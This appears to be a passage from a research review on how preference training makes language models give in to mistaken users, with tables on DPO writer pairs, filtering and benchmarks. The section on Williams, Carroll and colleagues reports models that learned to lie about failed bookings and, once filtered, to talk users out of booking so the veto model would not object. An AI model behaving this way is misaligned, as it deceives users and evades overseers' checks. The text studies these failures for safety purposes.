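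One likely reason is that the dataset has almost no conversations in which a user disputes a fact, so training almost never directly compares giving in to the user with keeping the correct answer. The model has to learn to give in from other differences between the writers, and nobody has identified which ones.

To test the idea more widely, Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families write new answers to the same prompts. They trained 15 student models, each on comparisons between answers from a different pair of writers. The log of the ratio between the two writers' rates explained about 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the pairs, with each writer's own rate in brackets. Before DPO, the student's rate was 12.5%.

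| Writer of chosen answers | Writer of rejected answers | Student's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | 5.1% |

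The third and fourth rows don't fit the explanation well. The two writers give in about equally often, but the student's rate still rises by nine to twelve points. In both rows the larger model wrote the chosen answers, so some other difference between stronger and weaker models may also make students give in. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing writers with similar rates, but judging by these two rows, that may not be enough.

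A further experiment changed only the models that wrote the answers. The official DPO stage of Tülu 3, another open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. It used answers from a mixture of models, with GPT-4-style judging to choose between them. When Blank and colleagues had Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B write new answers to the same prompts, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%.

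The contrast between the chosen and rejected answers also matters. Fine-tuning OLMo 3 on the chosen answers alone raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half of the rise under DPO. Six other methods that compare chosen and rejected answers produced rates of 32% to 45%, so switching from DPO to a similar method would not have helped.

### Why filtering barely helped

Removing the comparisons that activation ranking places highest had reduced harmful compliance in OLMo 2. When Blank and colleagues used the same method to try to stop the model from giving in to mistaken users, removing up to 60,000 of roughly 260,000 comparisons had little effect.

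They also tried logit-linear selection, which looks for comparisons that push a model in the same direction as a written instruction. A comparison scores high if the instruction makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Their instruction to yield to social pressure raised the rate of giving in from 22.6% to 38.6% on a separate set of questions. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring comparisons from the Qwen part raised the rate by less than three percentage points more than training on 25,000 random ones did. With OLMo 3's own training settings, there was no difference. Removing the same 25,000 comparisons from the data didn't help.

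Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly across the dataset. They also trained students on random samples of the Qwen comparisons:

| Comparisons used | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |
| All, about 125,000 | 38.1% |

This gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random sample would also include a proportional share of a few comparisons with large effects. It does show that much of the data is redundant, since 75,000 comparisons produce about the same rate as OLMo 3's full dataset. Blank and colleagues infer that a developer could discard over 70% of the full dataset without reducing the behaviour, but this applies only if all the remaining comparisons come from the Qwen part.

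The main evidence for a diffuse signal is the two failed searches and the absence of overt examples. A better search might still find that a smaller set of comparisons is responsible. But deleting the roughly 400 faulty comparisons in OLMo 3's data would almost certainly leave most of the rise in place, because so many others push the model in the same direction.

A defender of relabeling can argue that these labels recorded which model wrote an answer and so were not mistakes. The repair would then be to choose different writers, and the part with 23 writers produced a much smaller rise. The evidence is also limited to students with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answers written by AI models, and objections to multiple-choice answers. Blank and colleagues didn't test what happens when a user begins by saying that Sydney is the capital of Australia, which is a different problem from a user who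 is told "Canberra" and asks whether the model is sure. OLMo 3's data may have improved the first reply while making the model more likely to abandon it.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang and colleagues tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model changes a correct answer to a wrong one under pressure, using questions about mathematics and medicine. The second measures how often a model sides with a user's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The third, ELEPHANT, measures social sycophancy in answers to requests for advice.

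| Benchmark | Model | Base model | Before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
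| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

In all nine rows, the score before preference training was at least 92% of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. After fine-tuning on example answers, social sycophancy had risen sharply in every family, while the SycEval score was below the base model's. Base models often produce malformed replies, however, so their scores are less reliable.

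The 92% figure somewhat understates the role of preference training. A model with no tendency to agree would score 50% on the opinion test, so only the excess over 50% counts as sycophancy. Tülu 3's excess grew from 34.8 to 42.0 points during preference training, so that stage added about a sixth of the final excess.

The averages can also hide opposite changes. The ELEPHANT score in the table combines four measures, and DPO changed OLMo 3 more on other measures. In replies to people an online community had judged to be in the wrong, indirect language rose from 65.8% to 83.9%, while acceptance of the user's framing fell from 87.7% to 70.5%. This fall is consistent with labels that favour correcting false stances, although a questionable framing is not always a false claim.

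Later training can also contribute. OLMo 3's largest rise on the opinion test after the base model, from 81.8% to 93.5%, came from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Cleaner preference labels would not have directly prevented that rise.

Yang and colleagues also compared how much data each training stage used and how strongly that data evoked their activation direction for agreement. There were 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference comparisons, and the four datasets that evoked the direction most strongly all consisted of example answers. Many of the highest-scoring examples involved personas and cheerful words such as "glad", so the direction may partly reflect tone.

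Adding the vector to the activations also had little effect in OLMo 3, raising judged sycophancy by only 0.8 points, compared with 26.5 in SmolLM3 and 20.2 in Tülu 3. In all three families, the chosen answers activated the vector more strongly than the rejected ones, so the labels did favour it to some extent.

The best objection to Yang and colleagues' conclusion is that faulty labels in an older preference dataset could have caused the sycophancy in the example answers. Developers had stronger models write many of those answers, and the stronger models had been through preference training of their own. If that training made a model sycophantic, other models could have learned sycophancy from its answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because the developers of the stronger models haven't published their training data.

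### Why the two studies disagree about OLMo 3

Blank and colleagues found that the rate more than doubled during DPO, while Yang and colleagues found only a small rise in the same model. Much of the difference probably comes from what the user says. In SycEval, every objection supplies a wrong answer, sometimes with a claim of expertise or an invented citation. Blank and colleagues mainly tested objections that supply no answer, but they also tried six that name a wrong option.

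| Test | OLMo 3, before DPO | OLMo 3, after DPO | Tülu 3, before DPO | Tülu 3, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection names no answer | 12.5% | 31.6% | 11.4% | 7.0% |
| Objection names a wrong option | 97.5% | 96.7% | 71.4% | 61.2% |
| SycEval, user supplies a wrong answer | 60.5% | 63.8% | 50.9% | 45.1% |

When the user named a wrong option, OLMo 3 gave in almost every time even before DPO, so DPO could hardly have raised the rate. In both studies, preference training made Tülu 3 slightly less likely to give in.

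OLMo 3 started at 60.5% in SycEval, so a lack of room to rise doesn't explain the small change there. But the test also differs in other ways. Models write free-form answers, which another model grades, whereas Blank and colleagues make models choose one letter. Half of SycEval's wrong suggestions also come before the model has answered.

Small changes in the wording of an objection can have a large effect on how often a model gives in. After DPO, OLMo 3's rate of giving in ranged from 0% to 92% across the 11 objections that name no answer. An average over a different set of objections could have made DPO look harmless or much worse.

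Tests in which the user supplies a wrong answer match relabeling more closely, because the comparisons that need relabeling also start with a specific false claim. On these tests, OLMo 3 already had most of its sycophancy before it was trained on any preference data.

Cleaner labels might then have little effect. At an optimization strength of 2, a reward gap of 0.41 points in favour of correction would lower the rate of giving in only from 97.5% to 94.5%. A developer starting from such a model would need many more corrective comparisons, or better example answers at the earlier stage. Still, the results for Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 suggest that preference training can reduce sycophancy it didn't create. Their SycEval scores each fell by more than five points, without any effort to target faulty comparisons specifically.

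### When filtering leaves subtler behaviour

Even a successful filter may only change how a model misbehaves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the simulated users rated their new conversations with the model. The top-rated sixteenth became good examples for training and the bottom sixteenth became bad ones. Over several rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views.

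They then added a "veto" model, GPT-4o-mini, to screen the conversations before each round of training. They tried it in four ways:

- asking it whether the assistant's behaviour was harmful
- asking the same question with a set of written principles
- asking for a harm score from 1 to 5 and discarding anything above 2
- using harmful conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

Discarding a conversation is like dropping a faulty comparison, while using it as a bad example is closer to flipping the label. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best, and using the last two methods together didn't combine their advantages.

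In the booking task, the assistant's booking tool always failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when they heard about the error. Without a filter, the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. Adding a filter stopped the lying, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This also avoided reporting the error, and the veto model was less likely to object to it than to a lie.

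The veto model detected much of the harmful behaviour in the therapy and politics conversations and removed many of them, but the assistant still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that passed the filter.

Adding ordinary safety data didn't solve the problem either. Williams and colleagues drew up to 75% of the training data from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons, but this had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The models did score better on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have wrongly concluded that the added data had fixed the problem.

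Something similar could happen with false claims. Suppose a user planning a trip says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The starting model agrees openly 30% of the time, plans the trip without mentioning the capital 20% of the time, and corrects the user 50% of the time. Relabeling catches the open agreement but misses the answers that don't mention the capital. The next table uses invented scores and an optimization strength of 2.

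| Reply | Score before relabeling | Share after training | Score after relabeling | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees openly | +0.5 | 46% | −1.0 | 4% |
| Omits the correction | +0.4 | 25% | +0.4 | 45% |
| Corrects the user | 0 | 28% | 0 | 51% |

Relabeling helps by making corrections much more common. But a test that counted only open agreement would show a drop of about 90%, even though nearly half of the replies would still leave the user believing that Sydney is the capital.

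These experiments are two years old, and they show what can happen, not how often. The users were simulated, with feedback that Williams and colleagues designed to be easy to exploit, and newer critics might catch more than GPT-4o-mini did. The training also gave the model repeated chances to find behaviour that users liked and the filter allowed. Reinforcement learning with a reward model gives similar chances, unlike DPO on a fixed set of cleaned comparisons, because the assistant keeps writing new answers and the reward model may score some highly that give in to the user in subtler ways.

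### What changes when people choose the answers

Overt faulty comparisons are more common in human-labelled data than in OLMo 3's, so correcting them should remove more of the problem. Another result from Blank and colleagues supports this. Logit-linear selection failed on the Qwen comparisons but worked on data from Tulu 2.5, a mixture that includes HH-RLHF and other collections of human preferences. The comparisons it selected from that mixture made a student more sycophantic than a random sample of about the same size did. So at least in that mixture, some comparisons contribute more to sycophancy than others, which relabeling depends on. Blank and colleagues didn't test whether removing those comparisons makes a model less sycophantic, and they trained on only the first 20 tokens of each answer.

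Human votes can still favor the habits of the models that wrote the answers. On Chatbot Arena, the models that win most often may also be the ones that give in to mistaken users most often. A developer could check for this by measuring how often each model gives in, then averaging those rates separately over the chosen and rejected answers, with each model counted as often as it appears. Blank and colleagues did this for the part of OLMo 3's data that was written by many models. If the average is much higher for chosen answers, correcting individual labels may not be enough. Adding comparisons between two answers from the same model should weaken the signal, because the labels on those pairs can't favor one model over another.

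A developer using human labels also needs to test the model before preference training, with users who suggest a wrong answer and users who merely object. If the model already gives in to most of these users, the developer also needs to check the example answers. The same critic can search them for replies that accept a false claim. Examples have no rejected answer to swap in, so the developer would have to delete each such reply or write a better one.

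The risk that a model learns subtler ways of giving in is greatest when a company keeps collecting votes or thumbs-up ratings on its newest model, because each round brings answers that no earlier check covered. The critic then has to examine a new sample each round, including answers that don't correct the user's mistake. A fixed dataset such as HH-RLHF gets no new answers, so one careful check is more effective, although the model can still learn from any faulty comparisons the critic missed.
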